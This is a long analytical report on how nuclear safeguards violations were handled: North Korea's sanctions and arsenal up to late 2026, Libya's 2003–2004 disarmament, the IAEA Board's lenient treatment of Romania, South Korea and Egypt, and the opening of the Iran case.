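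North Korea would not shut the reactor until it had its $25 million. No commercial bank wanted to handle the transfer, so it eventually went through the US Federal Reserve and Russia's central bank in June. North Korea shut the reactor within weeks, and IAEA inspectors returned in July. This timing suggests that the money mattered to North Korea as well as the oil. The freeze was useful in negotiations mainly because the United States was willing to lift it.

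Disablement meant damaging the plants enough that repairs would take about a year. American specialists worked at Yongbyon alongside North Korean staff, who removed most of the fuel from the reactor. In June 2008 North Korea handed over a declaration of its plutonium programme, and on 27 June it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. It had still not given a convincing account of its enrichment work.

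The process broke down over verification. The United States wanted a written plan for checking North Korea's declaration before removing the country from the terrorism list, and in August 2008 North Korea stopped the disablement work in protest. Washington took it off the list in October, saying they had an understanding that inspectors could take samples. North Korea denied agreeing to this, and in December it refused to put sampling in writing. Inspectors needed samples to reconstruct its plutonium production, and samples had exposed its false declaration in 1992.

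Some fuel oil also arrived late, and Japan refused to contribute because North Korea had not accounted for Japanese citizens it had kidnapped. By early 2009 the other countries had delivered about three-quarters of the promised aid. North Korea launched a long-range rocket that April. After the Council condemned the launch, North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors. It tested a second nuclear device in May.

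Inspectors had been back for 21 months. North Korea did not restart the 5-megawatt reactor until 2013. But the used fuel had again remained in the country, and North Korea said later in 2009 that it had reprocessed this fuel. The deal therefore limited new production for about six years without reducing the stock of bomb material.

### Heavier sanctions after each test

The Council adopted nine more resolutions between 2009 and 2017, all unanimously. Two of these mainly added names to the sanctions lists. The table lists the other seven, together with the first two.

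| Resolution | What North Korea had done | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1695 (July 2006) | Fired seven missiles | Ban on missile-related trade |
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear goods and luxury goods, and asset freezes |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Ban on nearly all arms trade, and a panel of experts to monitor sanctions |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Compulsory inspection of suspicious cargo, and limits on banking |
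| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo, and limits on coal and iron exports |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Annual ceiling on coal exports |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports, and a ceiling on refined oil imports |
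| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile test | Lower oil ceiling, ban on machinery imports, and return of workers from abroad |

The Security Council adopted these resolutions in response to missile and nuclear tests. It did not respond comparably to violations that only inspectors or visitors could see. For example, it adopted no new sanctions when North Korea showed American scientists its enrichment plant in 2010.

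The early sanctions mainly targeted weapons, the people who traded in them and luxury goods. North Korea's total trade more than doubled between 2006 and 2014, most of it with China. Later resolutions targeted its main exports. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86% in 2018, to about $240 million, and that the economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. These are outside estimates of a country that publishes few statistics, but Chinese customs data also show a collapse in its sales to China. The sanctions also affected people outside the government. For example, the ban on machinery covered farm equipment, and aid agencies had to seek exemptions for it.

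Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, evidently wanted sanctions relief. He paused nuclear and long-range missile tests and met President Donald Trump in Singapore in June 2018. In Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the plants at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main civilian parts of five UN sanctions resolutions from 2016 and 2017. Trump refused, partly because North Korea had enrichment plants elsewhere. The deal would have removed most of the economic pressure while leaving North Korea with its warheads and other plants. After the refusal, North Korea kept all its plants and continued to enrich uranium.

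The sanctions had therefore made sanctions relief available as a bargaining chip, but a deal was now much harder to reach. In 2003 North Korea had one small working reactor and perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs. By the time the Council cut off most of North Korea's exports, the country had tested six nuclear devices.

### Evasion and the end of the expert panel

North Korea evaded the restrictions. The Council's panel of experts documented tankers transferring oil to North Korean ships at sea, and coal cargoes that reached foreign buyers under false papers. North Korean hackers also stole cryptocurrency, which cargo inspections and export bans could not prevent. In March 2024 the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February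 2025.

Russia and China had voted for every resolution through 2017, but in May 2022 they vetoed an American proposal for tighter sanctions. After invading Ukraine, Russia bought North Korean shells and missiles, in violation of the arms ban it had voted for. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which had been investigating those arms transfers. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel and China abstained. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April.

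Russia could close the panel with one veto because the panel's mandate needed a new Council vote every year. The sanctions had no end date, so lifting them would take a new vote, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. They remained legally binding, but the UN no longer had independent investigators to report who was breaking them. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement in October 2024. It publishes reports but has no UN mandate.

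South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korea's economy grew by 3.7% in 2024, helped by its business with Russia. In September 2026 the European Union complained in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) that Russian officials now called North Korea's denuclearisation a "closed issue".

### The arsenal in late 2026

Without inspectors in the country, the IAEA monitors the programme through satellite images and published material, including North Korea's own propaganda photographs. In its latest full report, dated 28 August 2026, it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing pictures of a visit by Kim in June with satellite images taken while the building was under construction. According to Reuters' *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*, the plant could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages.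 The IAEA also reported signs that a new annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, had started operating in January.

The expansion has continued since then. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board on 18 November that North Korea had begun another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported. Grossi also said the old 5-megawatt reactor was probably still running, according to 24 Chasa's *МААЕ* (2026).

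VERTIC, a British research group that specialises in verification, estimated in June that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson could together make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) summarises the analysis. At 15 to 25 kg per bomb, 375 kg would be enough for 15 to 25 bombs a year. This is an estimate of capacity, and nobody outside North Korea knows how well the centrifuges work or how much of the time they run. The reactor adds much less bomb material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) put the yield of the latest reprocessing campaign at 4 to 6 kg of plutonium.

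Estimates of the existing arsenal are also rough. In Seoul in April 2026, Grossi spoke of "a few dozen warheads", according to Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in its 2025 yearbook that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. These estimates depend partly on how much uranium and plutonium each weapon contains, which outsiders cannot measure.

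North Korea maintains that the IAEA has no authority over a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported in November that Trump wanted to meet Kim again and that North Korea had not replied. Kim had said earlier that he might return to talks if the United States dropped its "hostile policy" and respected North Korea's status as a nuclear state.

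## Libya, 2003–2004: disclosure in exchange for normal relations

In December 2003, while North Korea was claiming to turn its used reactor fuel into weapons, Libya announced that it would give up its secret nuclear programme. By March 2004 the United States had removed Libya's centrifuges, uranium gas and bomb drawings. Libya had never had a working enrichment plant, so it gave up much less than North Korea would have. In return, it regained trade with the United States and ended two decades of isolation.

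### A programme bought abroad

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and had a safeguards agreement from 1980. Under Muammar Gaddafi, its ruler since 1969, it soon began secret work on enrichment. A foreign specialist helped Libyan technicians until 1992, but they never produced a working centrifuge.

Libya's main supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme and sold its technology through a network of foreign businesses. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces their dealings to January 1984, when Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. By Libya's account, the official who heard the offer thought the country lacked the industry to use the technology. Libya bought some centrifuge information from Khan around 1990, felt it had overpaid, but returned to him for more in 1995.

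In 1997 the network supplied 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. Libyan engineers got one to run by October 2000 and began building three cascades, the largest with 64 machines. They had not finished any of the cascades by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

Libya had meanwhile received two centrifuges of a better design and ordered 5,000 more, later raising the order to 10,000. A working plant of that size could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for several bombs a year. Large quantities of parts began arriving in December 2002, but the network never delivered the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that are the hardest part to make.

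The rest of the programme was just as patchy. In 1986 Libya bought a plant from a Japanese company to process uranium ore concentrate. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), the plant came without assembly instructions and could not make uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges need. Khan's network sold Libya about 2 tonnes of hexafluoride in 2000 and 2001, although Libya said the agreement was for 20 tonnes. American intelligence agencies concluded that this material came from North Korea, but Hart and Kile report in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that IAEA scientists thought Pakistan was an equally likely source.

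In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also provided drawings and notes for a nuclear weapon, reportedly a Chinese design from the 1960s. Libya said it had nobody competent to judge them and had done nothing with them. The IAEA found this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. But inspectors found no sign of weapons work, and the agency concluded that Libya could not have made the weapon's components.

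Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, writes that Libya's programme failed repeatedly over three decades. She argues that dictators who rule weak states through personal power lack the institutions to manage such a programme, even with a great deal of foreign help. Her explanation fits Libya's failure to finish a cascade of 64 machines even though it owned thousands of centrifuge parts. Other governments still had reason to worry, because Libya had ordered a complete plant and might have found someone to make the rotors.

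### From Lockerbie to the weapons talks

The UN imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of an American airliner, not over the country's nuclear work. The bomb destroyed the plane over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988, killing 270 people, and investigators accused two Libyan agents. When Libya failed to cooperate with the investigation, the Security Council banned arms sales and flights to the country in 1992. It suspended the sanctions in April 1999, when Libya handed over the suspects for trial. The United States kept its own trade ban, which dated from 1986, and a 1996 law that penalized foreign companies for investing in Libyan oil.

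According to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?*, secret talks between Libya and the United States began late in Bill Clinton's presidency, with Britain playing a significant part. Martin Indyk, an American official involved in the talks, later wrote in the *Financial Times* that Libya had offered in 1999 to surrender its weapons programmes, but that the United States wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first. Libya placed its biggest centrifuge order after that offer. The offer may have been insincere, or Libya may have wanted more to trade.

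In 2002 Libya sent the Bush administration a series of messages about improving relations. American officials replied that Libya would have to settle the Lockerbie case, stop supporting terrorism and verifiably give up its banned weapons. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, the head of Libyan intelligence told British intelligence (MI6) that Libya was willing to meet the weapons condition. The CIA then joined the talks.

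In October 2003 a US-led operation intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Tripoli. CIA and MI6 officers first visited Libya's weapons sites later that month and returned in December. The search of the ship had missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya was cooperating by then and reported the delivery to the IAEA.

### Emptying the sites

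The IAEA did not know about these visits before Libya's announcement on 19 December. Findlay recounts that ElBaradei met American and British intelligence officers at his home two days later and berated their governments for not telling the agency about such a serious violation. The two governments had planned to remove the equipment without the IAEA, but Libya insisted on involving it. ElBaradei threatened to tell the Board that American and British interference was preventing him from doing his job.

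On 19 January 2004 he and John Bolton, a senior State Department official, agreed that the inspectors would measure and sample everything first. The United States could then remove it, but the IAEA would keep its evidence under seal until it had checked Libya's account.

The bomb drawings, the processing plant and the first uranium hexafluoride left for the United States that month. The last centrifuge equipment followed in early March. Russia took back 13 kg of highly enriched uranium fuel that it had supplied for a research reactor. More than 2,000 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate stayed in Libya, at Sabha, under safeguards.

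Inspectors visited every site they asked to see, including universities, missile factories and a huge irrigation project that outsiders had long suspected of hiding weapons work. They found only water pipes and pumping equipment at the irrigation project. Libya also signed an Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, and followed its terms before it took effect.

Libya could not document everything. It claimed to have surrendered all its weapon drawings, which the IAEA called "practically impossible" to prove or disprove. In 2008 the agency still could not fully reconstruct parts of the programme. It described Libya's account as "not inconsistent" with its own findings, meaning that nothing credible contradicted the account. The Board closed the special investigation even though some of the evidence needed to confirm the account was missing.

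Similar doubts had helped keep Iraq's file open for years. Governments probably tolerated them in Libya's case because Libya had volunteered so much, and because Britain and the United States wanted the agreement to succeed.

### A finding for information only

The Board found Libya in non-compliance on 10 March 2004, within days of the last centrifuge shipment. In its resolution, attached to Annan's *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2004), the Board noted "with concern" that Libya had breached its agreement over a long period, but commended Libya's efforts to put this right. The Board asked ElBaradei to report the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only".

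The wording let the Board meet its duty to report a finding while signalling that it wanted no penalty. Findlay explains that Libya, remembering Iraq, wanted assurance that no Council member would use the report to justify an attack. Some governments also hoped that lenient treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate. The Board could not tell the Council what to do with the information, but the Council's five permanent members also sit on the Board. On 22 April the Council's president issued a statement welcoming Libya's decision, and the Council took no further action.

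The finding put Libya's violation on record, but it cannot have caused Libya to disarm, because the equipment was already gone. In February ElBaradei had urged Iran and North Korea to follow Libya's example, according to Reuters' *International Atomic Energy Agency Says It Is Ready to Assist Libya*. Neither did, and Iran later complained that the Board had treated it more harshly than Libya.

### Why Libya gave up

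Bush administration officials credited their hard line, particularly the invasion of Iraq. Others credited the Lockerbie sanctions or the years of diplomacy. The order of events counts against any single explanation.

| Date | What Libya did | What other governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Went back to Khan for centrifuges | Kept UN sanctions in force |
| April 1999 | Handed over the Lockerbie suspects | Suspended UN sanctions |
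| 2000–2002 | Ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges | The United States kept its own sanctions |
| March 2003 | Offered MI6 a deal on its weapons | The United States and Britain invaded Iraq days later |
| August–September 2003 | Accepted responsibility for Lockerbie and agreed to pay $2.7 billion | Lifted UN sanctions |
| October 2003 | Admitted CIA and MI6 officers | Seized the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* |
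| December 2003 | Renounced its weapons programmes | Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, welcomed the decision |

Fear of invasion explains the timing of the approach to MI6 well, and Libya's anxiety about the Board's report also suggests the fear was real. But the secret talks had begun years earlier, and Libya was still importing centrifuge parts six months after American troops entered Baghdad. The seizure of the *BBC China* came too late to explain the approach, though it probably made further delay look pointless because it showed Gaddafi that foreign intelligence services knew about his supplier.

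Libya revived its nuclear programme while the UN sanctions were in force and expanded it after the Council had suspended them. The sanctions did help to get the Lockerbie suspects handed over, and together with the American sanctions they damaged an economy that depended on oil. Relief from the remaining American measures therefore mattered a great deal to Gaddafi. The Ploughshares Fund's *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* argues that he needed Western investment and markets to survive, and notes reports that his son Seif urged him to make the deal.

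Jentleson and Whytock give the most convincing account of how these pressures worked together. They divide American policy into three periods. In the 1980s the Reagan administration imposed unilateral sanctions and bombed Libya, with little success. The UN sanctions of the 1990s had mixed results. The secret talks that followed worked, in their view, because the United States now wanted Libya to change its policy rather than its government, answered Libya's concessions with its own, and could still make a credible threat. They also stress that economic trouble had turned part of the Libyan elite against confrontation.

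*They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on American and British coercion of Libya, agrees that Washington had to stop seeking Gaddafi's removal before any promise of safety could persuade him. By 2003 he had some reason to trust the offer, because the Council had suspended its sanctions when Libya handed over the suspects and lifted them after the settlement. Saddam Hussein had received no comparable reward.

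The programme's weakness also made it easier to give up. Libya's prime minister said that the weapons were consuming scarce resources and would have been of limited use. Peck, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics*, writes that Libyan officials had doubted the value of nuclear weapons since the 1990s. In *Giving Up on the Bomb*, a Wilson Center article, Braut-Hegghammer describes what Libya dismantled as a "failing program". The same offer might not have persuaded a government with a working plant, so Libya's decision is weak evidence of what such a government would do.

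### Gaddafi's fall and the value of the promise

*One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) called Libya a model for changing a regime's behaviour without changing the regime. In return for Libya's disclosure, the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Goldschmidt adds that France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Libya in 2007, and that Libya took a seat on the Security Council in January 2008.

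Gaddafi thought this was too little. In November 2004 he complained to the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that Libya had received neither proper compensation nor security guarantees, and warned that other countries would not follow its example. In late 2009 Libya delayed for a month the removal of its last highly enriched uranium, about 5 kg in used reactor fuel. American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks attribute the delay to Libyan anger over unkept promises.

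In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked the rebels. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and French forces began bombing two days later. NATO soon took over the campaign. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO's main aim was to overthrow him. NATO denied this, but the American, British and French leaders had written publicly in April that Libya had no future with Gaddafi in power.

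North Korea called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", as quoted in the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. In 2016 North Korea's state news agency said the governments of Saddam and Gaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programmes. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said his country would not take Libya's path.

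North Korea's account is misleading about 2003. Nobody has shown that Britain and the United States were planning an invasion when they made the deal, and they intervened more than seven years later because of an uprising. Gaddafi had also given up a failing programme, and might well have had no bomb by 2011 even if he had kept it. But a government deciding whether to disarm has to consider what its new partners might do years later, and Britain and the United States had helped to overthrow a leader who had kept his side of a nuclear deal with them.

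North Korea had already expelled its inspectors and tested two nuclear devices before the uprising, so Libya's fate cannot explain those decisions, but it did affect later diplomacy. In April 2018 Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea, meaning quick removal of the nuclear program, as in 2004. North Korea angrily rejected the comparison and threatened to pull out of the planned summit in Singapore. Trump then told reporters that he was not pursuing the Libya model and Kim would stay in power if he made a deal.

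## Romania, South Korea and Egypt: violations that drew no penalty

In 1992 the IAEA Board reported Romania to the Security Council over a tenth of a gram of plutonium. In March 2004 it found Libya in non-compliance while praising it for disarming. Yet it made no such finding against South Korea in November 2004, when it considered the country's secret enrichment and plutonium work, or against Egypt in 2005. As far as inspectors could tell, Romania, South Korea and Egypt had each made no more than about a gram of bomb-usable material, and none of the three was penalized.

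### Romania reports its former government

In 1992, staff reorganising Romania's nuclear research institute at Pitești found a solution containing about 100 milligrams of plutonium. A bomb needs tens of thousands of times as much. Scientists at the institute had separated the plutonium in December 1985 under the communist ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom Romanians overthrew four years later. Romania had asked the IAEA to exempt a small amount of used reactor fuel from safeguards, which the rules allow, and had then used the fuel for undeclared experiments.

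The new government reported the discovery on 29 April and asked for a special inspection, which confirmed its account in early May. Blix brought the case to the Board in June and called it non-compliance. According to the meeting record cited by Findlay, Blix conceded that safeguards were not designed to detect such small quantities but insisted that states must still observe their agreements scrupulously.

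The Board was satisfied that Romania had corrected the problem and thanked it for disclosing it. The Board still asked Blix to inform the Security Council, because it read the Statute as requiring a report. His letter, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), reported the matter "for information purposes", and the Council took no action.

The report did the new government no harm, because the blame fell on Ceaușescu. ElBaradei, who was then Blix's adviser, later wrote that Romania had wanted the inspection to discredit Ceaușescu further. Few governments have such a good reason to disclose a violation. After this and similar breaches elsewhere, the IAEA became more careful about exemptions and began routinely swabbing hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material.

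### South Korea's denials and disclosures

In November 1997 swabs from a hot cell in Seoul picked up two particles of irradiated uranium containing plutonium. South Korea had declared no work that could explain them. The technique was still new, so the IAEA treated the result cautiously and waited two years before raising it. South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium until March 2004, 22 years after the experiment, when a second set of samples had confirmed the first.

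ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) that scientists irradiated 2.5 kg of uranium in a research reactor in 1981. The following spring they dissolved it and tried to extract the plutonium. The fuel had contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, and South Korea thought less than 40 milligrams of it reached the final solution. South Korea also sent the IAEA false accounts. At the end of May 1982 it listed the fuel as still in the reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it, and in 1983 it wrote the fuel off as unirradiated.

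The enrichment work was much more recent. In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon vaporised uranium metal and used lasers tuned to give only the uranium-235 atoms an electric charge, so that they could collect those atoms separately. They produced 200 milligrams of uranium with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that South Korean officials denied having made bomb-grade uranium. Weapons usually contain uranium enriched above 77%, although a bomb is theoretically possible at that level.

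The IAEA had asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The visits would have been voluntary, so refusing them was probably not a violation in itself. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. The next month South Korea let inspectors into the centre but would not let them take samples, and it still said that the laser programme used no nuclear material. In August it disclosed the enrichment in its first declaration under the Protocol, saying that the government had discovered the experiments only in June.

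South Korea said that only KAERI's president had authorised the enrichment experiments. The Arms Control Association's news article *IAEA* reports that a diplomat in Vienna doubted this, citing the involvement of 14 government scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive the IAEA. South Korea had also run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, which it gave up under American pressure. These are reasons for suspicion, but they do not show that ministers knew about a laboratory project in 2000.

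After August 2004 South Korea cooperated actively. Inspectors interviewed scientists, took samples and sealed the dismantled equipment. They also uncovered uranium conversion work that South Korea had left out of its August declaration. This work had produced about 154 kg of undeclared uranium metal in the 1980s, but the IAEA could not confirm the total because the laboratories no longer existed. ElBaradei later wrote that South Korea was so embarrassed that it dismissed staff and set up a new oversight body.

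On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed on a conclusion by its chair (IAEA, 2004). The Board regarded South Korea's failure to report the experiments as "of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It also welcomed South Korea's cooperation. It adopted no resolution and did not refer the case to the Security Council. By 2007 inspectors had concluded that all nuclear material in South Korea was in peaceful use, the most favourable judgment they can give.

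### Egypt's unreported experiments

The Egyptian case began with published research. IAEA staff noticed papers by current and former officials of Egypt's atomic energy authority that described work the country had never declared. They raised the matter in September 2004, and inspectors went to the Inshas research centre near Cairo the following month. By February 2005 they had established that Egypt had failed to report:

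- 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, which is one chemical step away from the gas that centrifuges enrich;
- 3 kg of uranium metal and about 9.5 kg of thorium compounds;
- imported fuel rods containing 10% enriched uranium, some of which scientists had used in experiments on dissolving fuel;
- 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003, in which scientists irradiated small amounts of natural uranium and then dissolved it;
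- a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium, which a foreign company began building in the late 1970s and which Egypt tested in 1987 but never finished.

Dissolving irradiated uranium is a step towards separating plutonium, but Egypt went no further. Such experiments can also produce medical isotopes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, an article on Egypt, found no indication of a weapons programme, although Egypt had briefly pursued the option of nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

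Egypt said that it and the IAEA had interpreted its obligations differently. ElBaradei blamed sloppiness. He described rooms at Inshas that nobody had opened in a decade, and he had heard that Egypt tried to delay the first inspection only so that staff could clean up. Some people suspected ElBaradei, who was Egyptian, of going easy on his own country. But Olli Heinonen, a senior safeguards official, told Findlay that ElBaradei was keen to pursue the case, partly because he was standing for re-election, and Egypt had not supported his candidacy for the job.

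In his report, ElBaradei called Egypt's repeated failures "a matter of concern", omitting the word "serious" that he had used for South Korea. On 1 March 2005, Goldschmidt told the Board that he had "nothing to add" to the report (Goldschmidt 2005, *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*). According to Heinonen, Goldschmidt had wanted to accuse Egypt officially of non-compliance. The Board again endorsed a conclusion by its chair. It made no finding of non-compliance and did not report Egypt to the Security Council.

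| | Romania | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the case began | The new government reported it | IAEA swabs found plutonium, and South Korea later disclosed the enrichment | IAEA staff read Egyptian papers |
| Most sensitive work | Separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | Tried to separate plutonium in 1982 and enriched 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000 | Irradiated and dissolved uranium until 2003 |
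| Board's response | Accepted a report of non-compliance | Voiced "serious concern" but made no finding | Endorsed a report of "concern" but made no finding |
| Report to the Council | Yes, for information | No | No |

### The case for leniency

All three countries corrected their records and let inspectors check the work, and none had nearly enough material for a weapon. The Board might reasonably have doubted that the Security Council could add anything. At the November 2004 meeting, the American ambassador argued that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting, and ElBaradei took this as support for judging each case on its seriousness.

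Leniency may also encourage disclosure. South Korea was one of the first countries with past undeclared nuclear work to make a declaration under an Additional Protocol. If that declaration had led to a referral to the Security Council, other governments might have hesitated to sign such a protocol, or hidden their own undeclared work more carefully.

The small quantities involved are a weaker reason for imposing no penalty than they seem, because scientists can learn a good deal about laser enrichment from milligrams of uranium. ElBaradei accepted that the amounts were insignificant, but expressed "serious concern" about the nature of the work. Corrective action is a better reason, at least for South Korea, which spent three years helping inspectors resolve every open question.

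### Goldschmidt's objection

Goldschmidt calls the two decisions "unfortunate precedents". He accepts that neither country's military was involved and that neither had a policy of concealment, but he adds that some of South Korea's early conduct could look like an attempt to conceal its failures. He objects that by reporting nothing to the Council, the Board implied that undeclared enrichment and plutonium work did not count as non-compliance.

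He also disputes the likely reasons for sparing Egypt. Some of the activities were decades old, but the irradiation experiments had continued until 2003. Scientists had published some of the work, but if publication excused a failure to report, a state with a secret programme could publish something about it and later claim an oversight. The quantities were small, but the Board did not consider Iran's centrifuge tests trivial, even though they used only 1.6 kg of uranium gas.

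Goldschmidt is right that Egypt was still in breach despite these reasons. But they do bear on whether Egypt meant to deceive anyone, because a government hiding a weapons programme would be unlikely to let its scientists publish the evidence. The comparison with Iran is less persuasive, because Iran was testing its centrifuges as part of a hidden effort to build an enrichment plant. The Board could still have recorded Egypt's breach without seeking a penalty, as it had just done with Libya.

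Later events in Egypt strengthened his case. Goldschmidt's *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009) drew on a leaked copy of the IAEA's confidential annual safeguards report for 2008. A nationwide search that Egypt began after October 2006 had found more undeclared material, including depleted uranium. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas. Egypt suggested that they had arrived on contaminated transport containers, but the IAEA had not identified the source. Egypt's atomic energy authority had also told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all the nuclear material in the country, but ElBaradei's report to the Board did not mention this.

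The annual report nevertheless declared the issues from 2005 closed, without explaining how. Goldschmidt saw no reason to think that Egypt was deliberately evading safeguards. He worried that the IAEA seemed reluctant to report its own discoveries, some of which had reached the Board years late. Unlike South Korea, Egypt had no Additional Protocol and had decided not to sign one. A non-compliance finding in 2005 might have given the Board a reason to keep asking questions, though it could not have forced Egypt to accept the Protocol.

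One exchange suggests that Egypt feared exposure. After an IAEA official mentioned the particles at a conference, Egypt's ambassador sent ElBaradei a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei threatened to respond by giving the Board a detailed account of the incompetence inspectors had encountered in Egypt, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. Findlay presents this as a case in which threatening to report a state worked. But Egypt had only backed down from its complaint, and in late 2010 Heinonen still described the question of the particles as unresolved.

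### How far politics decided the outcome

The Board reported Romania to the Security Council but not South Korea, even though Romania had volunteered everything and South Korea had denied its work for years. The most likely explanation is that a report meant something different by 2004. In 1992 it was a formality for a Romanian government glad to expose its predecessor. After the North Korean crisis, and with the United States pressing for action against Iran, a report would have associated South Korea with those two countries.

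South Korea lobbied hard in Washington to avoid being reported to the Security Council. American officials disagreed, and those responsible for Korea did not want an ally treated like Iran. John Bolton suggested that a report could prove that South Korea was not seeking weapons, though others suspected that he wanted a precedent for reporting Iran. Goldschmidt adds that a report would have been embarrassing because South Korea was a party to the talks on North Korea's weapons, and that the Board had not yet made a finding on Iran's much graver violations. He believes that the Board's wish to keep Egypt out of the same category as Iran probably influenced its later decision on Egypt too.

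South Korea was an American ally and Egypt received large amounts of US military aid, but both had also cooperated, and their violations involved small quantities of material. Their ties to the United States and the merits of their cases both favoured leniency, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which mattered more. A better test would be a country hostile to the United States that had committed similar breaches and cooperated just as fully. Libya comes closest, but it had ordered a complete enrichment plant.

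The Board's leniency cannot have stopped the sensitive work, because South Korea's experiments had ended years earlier and Egypt had already abandoned its pilot plant. South Korea's disclosures were due more to the swabs and the Additional Protocol than to the Board's leniency. The protocol required South Korea to submit a fuller declaration and would soon let inspectors take samples at the laser centre.

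In 2009, Goldschmidt proposed that the Board adopt resolutions acknowledging that South Korea and Egypt had been in non-compliance, commend their cooperation and report both cases to the Council for information only. This would have treated them the same way as Romania, but the Board never did it.

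## Iran, 2002–2010: a delayed finding and six Council resolutions

South Korea and Egypt had finished most of their undeclared experiments by the time the Board discussed them, but Iran had been developing centrifuges in secret for 18 years and was building a plant for more than 50,000 of them. The Board still waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, largely because Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. After the suspension collapsed, the Security Council passed six resolutions in four years. Iran refused their main demand, and by June 2010 it had about 3,900 centrifuges enriching uranium.

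### Natanz, Arak and the missing gas

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei arranged to visit in October, but did not go until February 2003. At Natanz he saw a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and the much larger main plant, both still under construction. At Arak, Iran was building a plant to make heavy water, and in May it said it would also build a heavy-water reactor there, a type well suited to making plutonium.

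ElBaradei's first written report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), did not list either site as a violation. Under the rules Iran followed until that February, it did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It did not have to declare a heavy water plant at all.

The violations emerged when inspectors began asking about Iran's uranium. Iran admitted it had imported about 1.8 tonnes in 1991 without telling the IAEA, and claimed the amount was too small to report. In March 2003 inspectors noticed that one cylinder of uranium hexafluoride gas was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves.

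Iran had in fact used the gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. It first refused to let inspectors in, then showed them part of the workshop, and let them take samples only in August. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. Iran said the particles had come from imported centrifuge parts, and later tests on parts from the same suppliers mostly supported this. But Iran had previously said its centrifuge programme was home-grown.

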